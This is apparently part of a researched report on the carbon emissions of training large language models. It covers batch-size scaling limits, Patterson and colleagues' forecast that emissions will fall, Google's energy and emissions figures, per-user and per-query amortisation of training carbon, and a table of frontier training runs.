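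Load swings waste a little energy. In *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026) calculated that a rack whose load alternates between 5 kilowatts and 510 watts every second loses roughly 1% to 2% in efficiency compared with a steady load of the same average size.

### Critical batch size

Developers could avoid much of the waiting if they could give each chip more work between exchanges. The obvious way is to increase the batch size, the amount of text that the model processes before each correction to its parameters. A larger batch gives a more accurate correction, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this formula for the reduction in loss at each step:

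ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the most progress one step could make with an unlimited batch, and b_noise measures how much the corrections vary from one sample of text to another. When b is far below b_noise, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step, so the run needs about half as many steps and no more text in total. When b equals b_noise, which is called the critical batch size, doubling the batch adds only a third to the progress per step. Beyond that size, a larger batch increasingly wastes text, compute and electricity.

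A better model can use larger batches, because its remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reason that the critical batch size should be inversely proportional to reducible loss. Under the Chinchilla law, reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−1/6), so the critical batch size would grow roughly as C^(1/6). Researchers at DeepSeek reported faster growth, as C^0.33, although many of their models were trained on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends.

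Direct measurements point to something in between. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) compared how many steps models of different sizes needed to reach the same loss with different batch sizes, and found that the critical batch size grows with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted law, in which critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, C, then critical batch size grows as about C^0.24.

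The difference matters a great deal for very large runs. The table shows the effect of using 1,000 times the compute, which under the Chinchilla law means about 32 times as many tokens.

| Growth of critical batch size | Increase in batch size | Increase in number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/6), theoretical | 3.2× | 10× |
| About C^0.24, measured | 5× | 6× |
| C^0.33, DeepSeek | 10× | 3× |

Each step depends on the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel. In the theoretical case, the developer would have to finish each step in a tenth of the time to fit ten times as many steps into the same three months. The developer would need 1,000 times as many chips of the same kind, and each would have a tenth as much work to do between exchanges.

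Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this for dense models on H100s, also with a three-month deadline. With the theoretical growth rate, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With DeepSeek's rate, this happened at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. The limit therefore varies by about five orders of magnitude depending on one poorly known exponent.

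CarbonScaling gives a similar result. Jiang and Chen tested DeepSeek's batch scaling along with two methods that reduce communication and make better use of memory. None of the three made much difference for models below roughly 10¹⁴ parameters, whose training runs emit less than about 10 million tonnes. Above that size, faster batch scaling cut emissions markedly by keeping the chips busy, and it worked best with the projected future chips.

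Developers already have one practical way to use larger batches. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size changes during a run, so they started training with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. A model with 1 billion parameters reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. Because each step processes more text, fewer steps don't necessarily mean less arithmetic, but the larger batches let a developer use more chips without leaving them idle.

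### How far the results apply

Jiang and Chen's result is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in model size multiplies compute by about 54, although they write in their abstract that carbon emissions "scale exponentially with LLM size". Other findings concern growth over time and describe what developers chose to buy. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) estimates that the impacts of training rose exponentially between 2012 and 2024, and *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that developers seem to have used more efficient chips mostly for larger runs.

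The most striking results are for models far larger than any that exist. Training a model with 10¹⁵ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than 1,300 times as much text as Llama 3.1 was trained on. A run that emitted 10 million tonnes would produce over 1,000 times the emissions Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model. If all of those emissions came from electricity at CarbonScaling's carbon intensity, a three-month run would draw an average of about 36 gigawatts. The United States added 41 gigawatts of generating capacity in all of 2024, according to Ardestani and colleagues. Jiang and Chen also seem to have made a mistake in describing the largest models. They say their widest model has up to 10¹⁶ parameters, but their formulas give more than 10²⁰ for that width.

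In terms of compute, though, the point where utilisation becomes a problem isn't so distant. CarbonScaling's formulas imply that training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters would take roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that level about three years after Grok 4, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's lower threshold sooner.

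By then the hardware will have changed in ways that CarbonScaling only partly covers. Its projections include faster links but not links that join more chips. Meta's GB200 system connects 72 GPUs through fast links, compared with eight in a standard H100 server. Fernandez and colleagues expect larger groups to reduce the time GPUs spend waiting. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, joining all the H100s in a cluster through such links raised the threshold for dense models from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

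The three-month deadline is another choice. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the largest run that keeps its chips busy grows with the square of the training time, so doubling the deadline to six months would allow a run four times as large before utilisation fell. A developer willing to wait could use a smaller cluster and emit less for the same model. CarbonScaling instead adds GPUs until the run meets the deadline, even when many will be partly idle.

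The electricity assumption, by contrast, probably makes CarbonScaling's totals too low for a typical grid. The figure of 127 grams per kilowatt-hour comes from one data-centre location in Faiz and colleagues' list, where 91% of the energy is carbon-free. The other three locations have between 296 and 394 grams. At the world average of 445 grams, operational emissions would be 3.5 times as high. A clean grid also makes embodied carbon a larger share of the total and widens the gap from the ideal case, which leaves embodied carbon out. Jiang and Chen use the same figure for their future chips, so their results can't show whether cleaner power would offset growth in compute.

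Training methods barely change either. The three that Jiang and Chen test affect how fully the chips are used, but not how much arithmetic it takes to reach a given loss. In CarbonScaling, a model trained on the chips projected for eight years from now needs the same number of FLOP to reach that loss as it does today.

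## The view that training carbon will level off and then fall

Patterson and colleagues base their forecast on better training methods and cleaner electricity, which CarbonScaling mostly leaves out. They predict a decline by 2030 if everyone who trains machine-learning models adopts four practices. The forecast covers image recognition, translation and other kinds of machine learning as well as large language models, and it counts only operational carbon.

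### Four practices

For each practice, Patterson and colleagues estimate how much a good choice improves on an ordinary one.

| Practice | Ordinary choice | Better choice | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dense model | Sparse model, such as a mixture of experts | 5–10× less computation |
| Machine | General-purpose processor | TPU or recent GPU | 2–5× more work per watt |
| Mechanisation | A company's own server rooms | Cloud data centre | 1.4–2× less energy |
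| Map | Average location | Location with the cleanest electricity | 5–10× less carbon per unit of electricity |

Multiplying the factors at the top of each range gives a 100-fold cut in energy and a 1,000-fold cut in emissions, which Patterson and colleagues quote as upper limits. Multiplying those at the bottom gives 14-fold and 70-fold cuts. Patterson's September 2022 slides, *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, repeated the upper limits but put smaller factors beside the recommendations: 2 to 4 each for models and chips, 1.4 for data centres and 5 to 10 for location. Multiplied together, these give a cut in emissions of between 28-fold and 224-fold.

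How much carbon a developer can save depends on its current setup. One that already trains on TPUs in an efficient cloud data centre has made two of the four changes, and can save more only through better models, newer chips and sites with cleaner electricity.

### A 747-fold cut for the 2017 Transformer

The first case study examines how much a developer could later cut the carbon emitted in training a model as good as the Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend. The baseline is training on a P100, a 2016 Nvidia chip made for graphics, in an average data centre with a PUE of 1.6 and a carbon intensity of 0.488 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Google's Evolved Transformer (2019) reached the same quality 1.3 times as fast, and its Primer (2021) did so 4.2 times as fast. Both came from neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs. The table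 gives the reduction from each change, relative to 2017.

| Change | By 2019 | By 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | 1.3× | 4.2× |
| Better chip (TPU v2, then TPU v4) | 5.7× | 13.7× |
| More efficient data centre | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Cleaner electricity | 6.1× | 9.0× |
| All four, emissions | 65× | 747× |

By 2021 energy use had fallen 83-fold, and cleaner electricity cut emissions by a further factor of nine. The change of chip contributed most, partly because the P100 was such a poor starting point.

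The factor for electricity is less certain. A ninefold cut from 0.488 tonnes per megawatt-hour implies about 0.054. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) places this training run at Google's Oklahoma site, for which the second case study uses 0.088. At that intensity the total reduction would be about 460-fold. That is still very large, but the headline number depends heavily on the choice of grid.

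### GPT-3 and GLaM

The second case study covers models that were at the frontier when they were trained. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100 chips in a Microsoft data centre in 2020. Google trained GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model, on TPU v4 chips in Oklahoma in 2021. GLaM scored better than GPT-3, and it has nearly seven times as many parameters but uses only 8% of them for each token.

| | GPT-3 | GLaM |
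|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 1,162 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 95 billion |
| Accelerator-years | 405 | 144 |
| Energy (MWh) | 1,287 | 456 |
| Carbon intensity (tCO2e/MWh) | 0.429 | 0.088 |
| Operational carbon (tCO2e) | 552 | 40 |

Training GLaM emitted 14 times less carbon than training GPT-3, because it used 2.8 times less energy and its electricity was 4.9 times less carbon-intensive. Dividing energy by chip-hours gives about 360 watts per chip for both models, including overheads, so the entire energy saving came from using fewer chip-hours.

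The grid mattered more than Google's changes to the model and chips combined. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in Oklahoma without changing anything else, the run would have emitted about 113 tonnes. If Google had trained GLaM on GPT-3's grid, it would have emitted about 196 tonnes. A developer can move to Oklahoma only once, and only while the site has room and clean power to spare. Patterson answered the worry that the greenest sites would fill up by saying that demand would lead companies to build more of them.

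The comparison is conservative in two ways. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GLaM only until it matched GPT-3 would have halved its energy and emissions, to about 230 megawatt-hours and 20 tonnes. They also leave out Google's annual purchases of renewable energy, which would have brought the market-based figure to zero.

### The dispute with Thompson and colleagues

Patterson and colleagues wrote partly in response to a much more pessimistic forecast. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues had argued that deep learning depends more on computing power than other techniques do, in part because its models often have more parameters than data points. In IEEE Spectrum (2021), they plotted the error rate of image-recognition systems on the ImageNet benchmark against the computation used to train them, and extended the trend from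 11.5% error to 5%, which it would reach in 2025. Training a system with 5% error would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

Patterson and colleagues trace the forecast to a faulty estimate by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In 2019 the three estimated that the search that found the Evolved Transformer had emitted 284 tonnes, 88 times Google's own figure of 3.2 tonnes. Because they had no access to Google's data, they assumed older chips, an average American data centre and an average grid, which made the estimate about five times too high. They also assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it had used small stand-ins, which inflated the estimate by a further factor of almost 19.

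Other researchers then mistook the figures for the search, which Google ran once, for those of training the model it found. They wrote that training the Evolved Transformer took two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. According to Patterson and colleagues, training the model took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms, about 1/120,000 of the published 284 tonnes.

The rebuttal convincingly corrects those numbers, but it weakens the extrapolation less. The search was for a translation model, whereas the line in IEEE Spectrum relates computation to errors on images. A mistaken conversion from computation to carbon would raise or lower the forecast tonnage without changing the line's slope, and Patterson and colleagues don't recalculate the New York comparison.

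Their broader and stronger objection is that Thompson and colleagues extended a trend without allowing for better algorithms and hardware. The 747-fold reduction shows how inaccurate such a projection can become within four years. But the Thompson trend line, like a scaling law, estimates only what an improvement would require with existing methods.

### Machine learning's share of Google's energy

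Patterson and colleagues measured the energy Google used for machine learning during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021 to see whether better practices hold down the total, which case studies can't show. They counted all TPUs and GPUs, with their servers and networking, and estimated how much energy CPUs used to run trained models. Machine learning accounted for 10–15% of Google's energy use in each year, although it made up 70–80% of the company's floating-point arithmetic. Training used about two-fifths of that energy, or roughly 4–6% of the company's total.

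They take the steady share as a strong sign that energy use for machine learning "is not skyrocketing". But Google's total electricity use was growing, so a steady share means that machine learning's use grew too. Google's *Environmental Report 2021* (2021) puts the total at 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019, and its *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) gives 18.3 for 2021. At an unchanged share, machine learning's consumption rose by about half in those two years. Because the share is given only as a range of 10–15%, consumption could also have more than doubled, if the share rose from the bottom of the range to the top, or not grown at all, if it fell from the top to the bottom.

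Patterson and colleagues suggest that the share stayed level for an economic reason as well as a technical one, because "everything has a budget". If they are right, the share was stable partly because Google chose to spend a steady proportion of its resources on machine learning, and a larger budget would raise it even if efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

### Fixed quality and a moving frontier

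The Transformer's 747-fold reduction averages about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI finds. If developers could keep up that rate of reduction on the largest runs, emissions per run would barely change.

Most of the reduction doesn't offset the growth in compute that Epoch AI reports. Its figure counts the arithmetic developers actually performed, so it already reflects any savings from models that reach the same quality with less arithmetic. Only better chips, more efficient data centres and cleaner electricity can offset that growth. Between 2019 and 2021, after the initial switch away from graphics chips and average data centres, better chips cut energy use 2.4-fold in the Transformer case and cleaner electricity cut emissions a further 1.5-fold, while the data centres stayed the same. Together, these changes cut emissions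 for the same computation about 3.6-fold in two years. Compute growing fivefold a year would have increased 25-fold over the same period, so emissions per run would have risen about sevenfold.

The upper limit, a factor of 1,000, has the same problem. If a developer switched overnight from the worst of the ordinary choices to the best alternatives and gained the full factor, fivefold annual growth would cancel the gain in 4.3 years.

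GLaM is better evidence for Patterson and colleagues' view, because it outperformed the previous frontier model and still emitted less. The reduction would have been smaller without a large shift to a cleaner grid, and not all later models followed the pattern. The emissions Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model were about 16 times GPT-3's.

*Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 machine-learning models from a nine-year period, has evidence for both sides of the argument. It found that emissions from training machine-translation models peaked in 2019 and then fell, much as one would expect for a task on which quality was already good. Across the whole sample, however, some models from 2019 to 2021 emitted orders of magnitude more than any earlier model. Both trends are uncertain because the sample may not represent the field.

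The forecast is hard to test because, if total emissions rise, its defenders can reply that the field never adopted the practices it depends on. That defence is weaker for Google, which makes the company the best available check. In July 2024 its chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, repeated the 100-fold and 1,000-fold figures and wrote that Google was using all of the practices, according to Data Center Frontier's *Google's Latest Emissions Reporting Discerns Decarbonization Hurdles Amid Data Center, AI Expansion* (2024). Google's environmental report, published the same week, showed that the company's total emissions had risen 13% in a year.

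### Google's energy and emissions since 2019

The table combines Google's company-wide figures. The 2025 emissions come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, the 2025 electricity total from New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*, and the carbon-free share from S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). That share is the proportion of the data centres' electricity that Google matches, hour by hour and on the same grid, with carbon-free sources.

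| Year | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based emissions (million tCO2e) | Market-based emissions (million tCO2e) | Carbon-free share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 61% |
| 2020 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 67% |
| 2021 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 2022 | 21.8 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 2023 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 64% |
| 2024 | 32.2 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 2025 | 43.6 | 15.1 | 2.8 | 65% |

Google's electricity use grew about 3.6-fold in six years, and its location-based emissions grew threefold. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives the average carbon intensity of Google's grids, which fell by only about 17%, from 0.42 to 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

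Market-based emissions look better. They have fallen since 2023, while electricity use has risen by more than 70%. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, presents the latest fall as proof that Google can grow without raising its emissions. Part of that fall may come from a change in accounting. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved emissions from overhead electricity in rented data centres out of this total and into a supply-chain category of 555,000 tonnes. Adding that category back would give 3.4 million tonnes, more than in 2024, although the 2024 figure may not have covered all of the same electricity. Google's own comparison gives a 3% fall.

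These totals can't show what happened to training, because they include Search, YouTube and Google's cloud customers, all of which the 2025 report lists as reasons for growth alongside AI. Machine learning's share of the company's electricity has probably risen above 15%, though. If it had stayed at 15%, everything else would have had to grow from about 16 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 37 in 2025, or 23% a year. This is possible, since Google's total grew about that fast between 2019 and 2021. But the growth of its data centres' consumption has sped up, from 17% in 2023 to 27% in 2024 and, by S&P Global's figures, 38% in 2025. Brandt links the surge to AI and writes that the company is building AI infrastructure "faster than the grid is decarbonizing".

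Google's record also shows continued gains from two of the four practices, better chips and better models, but little from the other two. The company describes Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, as nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first cloud TPU from 2018, an improvement of about 63% a year. Google also reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the quality of the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra with less compute. Its data centres had almost no overhead left to cut, and their average PUE went from 1.10 in 2020 to 1.09 in 2024. The carbon-free share of its electricity has hovered around 65% since 2020. Maintaining that share while consumption nearly tripled is an achievement, but it did not reduce emissions per unit of electricity.

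According to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), efficiency and clean-energy purchases avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. Brandt estimates that without these measures the company's footprint would have been five times as large. The 58 million tonnes is the difference between actual emissions and those in a scenario where Google took no action. With less efficient chips, the same computing would have cost far more and Google would surely have bought less of it, so the figure overstates what efficiency prevented.

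Most of Google's reported emissions now come from outside its own operations. The total it counts towards its climate target rose 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase it has reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). That total was 81% higher than in 2019. ESG Dive notes that it leaves out some purchased goods and subtracts certificates that Google buys to cover part of its suppliers' electricity. The full inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed comes to 18.8 million tonnes. Emissions from capital goods (mainly servers, networking equipment and buildings), plus a small amount from the use of Google's devices, rose from 4.6 million tonnes in 2023 to 9.0 million in 2025.

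Patterson and colleagues left manufacturing out of their forecast, so this increase doesn't contradict it. They wrote that manufacturing was probably the larger climate problem for information technology, but they meant mainly the 1.5 billion smartphones and 340 million PCs made in 2021, compared with about 10 million servers.

The forecast could still come true, because it runs to 2030 and Google has contracts for clean power that has not yet been delivered, including a record 12 gigawatts signed in 2025. If chips keep improving by about 63% a year and electricity gets no cleaner, operational carbon from training will fall once total training compute grows more slowly than that.

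## The view that training is a small part of AI's carbon

If training emissions are small, it may matter little whether they rise or fall. The writer Andy Masley (2026), in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, compares training with manufacturing, since a developer makes a model once and then hundreds of millions of people use it. News coverage usually compared a training run with things that one person does, so GPT-3's 552 tonnes were equated with the yearly emissions of 112 cars. Any popular product looks wasteful by that standard. Masley estimates that making a year's iPhones, about 230 million, emits some 12 million tonnes.

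He divides emissions by users instead. A high estimate for training GPT-4 is 15,000 tonnes, and ChatGPT had perhaps 100 to 200 million weekly users at the time, which gives 75 to 150 grams per user, about the same as making one CD. For a current frontier model, he estimates 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes. His middle value of 80,000 tonnes, divided among ChatGPT's current 900 million weekly users, gives 89 grams each. By his figures, iPhone production emits 80,000 tonnes in about two and a half days.

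Many models have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so dividing their training emissions by ChatGPT's user count understates their emissions per user. Still, dividing by users works for deciding whether one person should feel bad about using a chatbot, though not whether 80,000 tonnes is worth worrying about, because the total is the same however many people share it.

### Grams per query

Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a paper from Amazon, divide by requests:

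training carbon per request = total training emissions ÷ requests served over the model's lifetime

Two of their usage levels, 100 million and 2.5 billion requests a day, make reasonable low and high cases. They also list how long several well-known models stayed in service, from 13 months for Claude 2 to 25 months for GPT-4. For a run that emitted 80,000 tonnes:

- **Low usage:** 100 million requests a day for 13 months is about 40 billion requests, or 2.0 grams each.
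- **High usage:** 2.5 billion requests a day for 25 months is about 1.9 trillion requests, or 0.042 grams each.

Answering queries also takes electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) collects estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours for a typical text query. At 0.3 watt-hours and the average US carbon intensity of electricity, 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, answering one query emits about 0.11 grams. Training would account for 95% of the combined carbon from training and answering queries under low usage, and 28% under high usage.

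Bashir and colleagues get lower shares for training at the same two volumes, 63% and 6%. They assume a training run of 45,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what GPT-4 used, whereas 80,000 tonnes corresponds to more than 200,000 megawatt-hours at the average carbon intensity of American electricity. At 10 million requests a day, even their smaller run accounts for 94% of the total.

The average energy per answer matters just as much. Better software and chips reduce it, which raises training's share. But an AI agent that reasons through a task can use about 50 watt-hours of GPU electricity on one request, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Our World in Data. If a heavily used model mostly did such work, training would be a tiny part of the total.

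Training's share is still uncertain when we count tokens instead of requests. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting method for companies that buy AI services, assumes a training run of 10,000 tonnes and a lifetime of 10¹⁴ tokens, though no frontier developer publishes lifetime token counts. Under these assumptions, training makes up 32% to 56% of an example company's AI footprint, depending on how the company estimates the rest. With ten times as many lifetime tokens the share falls to 5%, and with a tenth as many it rises to 83%.

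### Experiments and failed runs

The main reply to Masley is that the final training run is only part of making a model. Developers also run experiments at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to the final runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

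For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the FLOP in each released model into dollars, using assumed ranges for utilisation and hourly chip prices. The error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, and the figure would be about 12% without that model's final run. Masley cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

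The table applies these ratios to the 80,000-tonne run. The last column compares training with the 0.11 grams for a short text answer.

| What counts as training | Tonnes | Grams per request, low usage | Grams per request, high usage | Training's share, high usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 80,000 | 2.0 | 0.042 | 28% |
| All development, 2.2 times the final run | 176,000 | 4.5 | 0.093 | 46% |
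| All development, at MiniMax's ratio (4.4) | 354,000 | 9.0 | 0.19 | 63% |
| All development, at Z.ai's ratio (8.1) | 650,000 | 16 | 0.34 | 76% |
| All development, at OpenAI's ratio (10.4) | 833,000 | 21 | 0.44 | 80% |

Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), an Epoch AI overview, gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy for developing the model. On the average American grid, that causes about 0.22 grams of emissions, which is within the range implied by the high-usage column after adding the emissions from generating the answer. An average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

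Masley doubles his estimate for GPT-4 from 15,000 to 30,000 tonnes to cover hardware, buildings and failed runs, because the total for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, roughly doubled from 25 to 50 tonnes. But in Bashir and colleagues' breakdown, the 50 tonnes includes idle servers, shared infrastructure and hardware manufacturing, but not experiments or failed runs. Adding those brings BLOOM's total to 124 tonnes, about five times the original 25. Masley's 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4 was a high estimate that may already allow for some experiments. His figure for current models leaves less room for them because it is based on the electricity used by final runs.

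Even so, his comparison with consumer products holds up well. At the ratios Denain and Wu found, development emits 0.4 to 0.9 kilograms for each of ChatGPT's 900 million users, compared with about 52 kilograms for making one iPhone.

Denain and Wu measured spending rather than FLOP. Chips are less busy during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Spending may be the better guide to carbon, though, because developers pay for chips by the hour and idle chips still draw power. The multiples in the table are rough either way.

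### What to include, for how long, and per what

An analyst who wants a single figure for training carbon per request has to make three choices, and no standard settles any of them.

Estimates of training emissions depend on what they include. The final run produced 37% of the project's emissions for BLOOM, about 50% for OLMo, another open language model, and 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. Bashir and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar designs need more experiments, so the ratio of total emissions to final-run emissions for one developer's model may not apply to another's. Developers also keep updating models after release, and it isn't clear whether an update extends the old model or creates a new one. If every company that uses an openly released model such as Llama 3 reports all the emissions from training it, the same emissions will be counted thousands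 of times, and if no company reports them, they won't be counted at all.

**Model lifetime.** Developers retire a model when something better appears, and nobody can predict when that will happen at the start of training. Bashir and colleagues recommend starting with a cautious forecast, revising it as usage data come in, and calculating a final figure when the model is retired. Nobody can calculate that final figure for an open model, because its users run it on their own machines.

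Dividing training emissions across a model's use requires choosing a unit. Requests vary widely in size, since a one-word classification and a 4,000-token conversation each count as one. Tokens are a fairer measure for text, but they don't apply to images or video and can miss the computation used for reasoning. The time a request occupies a chip tracks resource use best, but it is harder to forecast and means little to users.

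Bashir and colleagues estimate that these choices can change the result by factors of about 5 for what to include, 2 for lifetime and 6 to 25 for the unit. They multiply the three and conclude that two defensible reports on the same model could differ by more than two orders of magnitude. This is true only if the factor for the unit is above about 10, since the low end of its range gives a 60-fold difference. The choice of unit also differs from the other two because allocating training carbon by tokens shifts it from short requests to long ones without changing the average over all requests.

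*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends reporting training on a separate line until there is some agreement. This seems sensible because readers can then apply their own assumptions about usage.

### How AI's energy divides between training and use

Measurements of whole companies avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on forecasting how many requests a model will serve. Our World in Data concludes that running models probably uses more energy than training them. Its evidence is that training Grok 4 took about 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. This compares one final training run with a year of AI worldwide, and doesn't count the energy used for all other training runs and experiments as training.

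The best recent evidence suggests that the leading developers split their compute more evenly between development and use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025 and used more for development in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI compiled, so development made up 60% of the total. OpenAI's even split also suggests that its average request takes much more energy than a short chat, since the table's 80% for OpenAI assumed only short chats.

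These companies aren't typical of the whole sector. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If the five used half and put half of that into development, their development work would take about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If final runs were 10% to 23% of development, as at the three companies above, their final runs would take only 2% to 6% of the world total. Other companies train models too, so the worldwide shares for development and final runs could be higher.

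So final training runs are probably a small part of AI's energy use, as Masley's side argues, but model development is not. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "training".

### AI's share of world electricity and emissions

AI as a whole still uses a fairly small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours. Our World in Data attributes 155 terawatt-hours to AI-focused centres, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity. AI's share is higher in the United States, probably around 2%, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting. Data centres of all kinds cause less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions, according to an earlier IEA report that Ostrovsky cites.

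At the world-average carbon intensity of 0.445 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 155 terawatt-hours would emit about 69 million tonnes. If the five leading developers' research and training used a quarter of that electricity, they would emit about 17 million tonnes, somewhat more than Masley's figure for a year's iPhones. This rough estimate is probably high, because the five used less than half of the world's AI compute. But it shows how much Masley's comparison depends on counting one model at a time. He limits his argument to individual models and accepts that all AI training together may grow to whole percentage points of American electricity use.

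### Small now and growing

Even if training emits little carbon now, that doesn't mean its growth is unimportant, because small emissions can still matter if they grow quickly.

The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. It expects shortages of chips, memory and grid connections to slow construction, so that this use triples by 2030, or grows about 25% a year. It projects that emissions from all data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, still only about 2% of the electricity sector's total. If electricity use by AI-focused centres instead kept growing 50% a year, it would reach nearly 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than the 950 the IEA projects for all data centres.

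The leading developers are growing faster than the sector as a whole. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the power it needs, has tripled each year since 2023, reaching 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is also tripling each year. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. He expects growth on that scale to start to affect the climate appreciably.

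Measuring carbon per user can hide this growth. By Masley's estimates, the emissions from training a frontier model rose four- to sixfold after GPT-4 while ChatGPT's audience grew five- to ninefold, so the amount per user stayed level or fell. The audience can grow only about ninefold more before it includes everyone on Earth, but compute has no such limit. Masley expects that training may eventually emit as much per user as buying a piece of computer hardware does, and thinks much more capable models would be worth those emissions.

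If developers keep making training runs larger and emissions per run double every year, in line with Ostrovsky's estimate for the power that frontier training needs, emissions would rise from 80,000 tonnes per run to 2.6 million in five years. That would still be less than 3 kilograms for each of today's 900 million users. But if experiments are included at the ratios Denain and Wu found, developing that model would emit 11 to 27 million tonnes, about one to two times as much as making a year's iPhones.

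## Has training carbon risen from one model generation to the next?

Training emissions from the largest models have risen about threefold a year on average since 2020, although not steadily. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released five years later, emitted about 154,000 tonnes. Between the two, emissions were nearly flat for more than a year and then jumped.

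### The largest runs since 2020

In the table, "reported" means that the developer published the figure or the inputs for a simple calculation of it, such as the parameter and token counts for the 6ND rule. Outsiders estimated the other figures.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Energy (MWh) | Operational carbon (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ (reported) | 1,287 (estimated) | 552 (estimated) |
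| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimated) | 45,000 (estimated) | 5,184 to 15,000 (estimated) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (reported) | 21,600, chips only (reported) | 8,930 (reported) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ (estimated) | – | 59,200 (estimated) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimated) | 310,000 (estimated) | 72,816 to 154,000 (estimated) |

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute wrote with Epoch AI, gives the compute figure for Grok 3. It puts Grok 3 at 20 times GPT-4's compute, so the GPT-4 figure is one-twentieth of Grok 3's. Bashir and colleagues assumed the energy figure for GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the emissions for Grok 3 and the lower emissions figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4. The upper emissions figure for GPT-4 comes from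 Masley.

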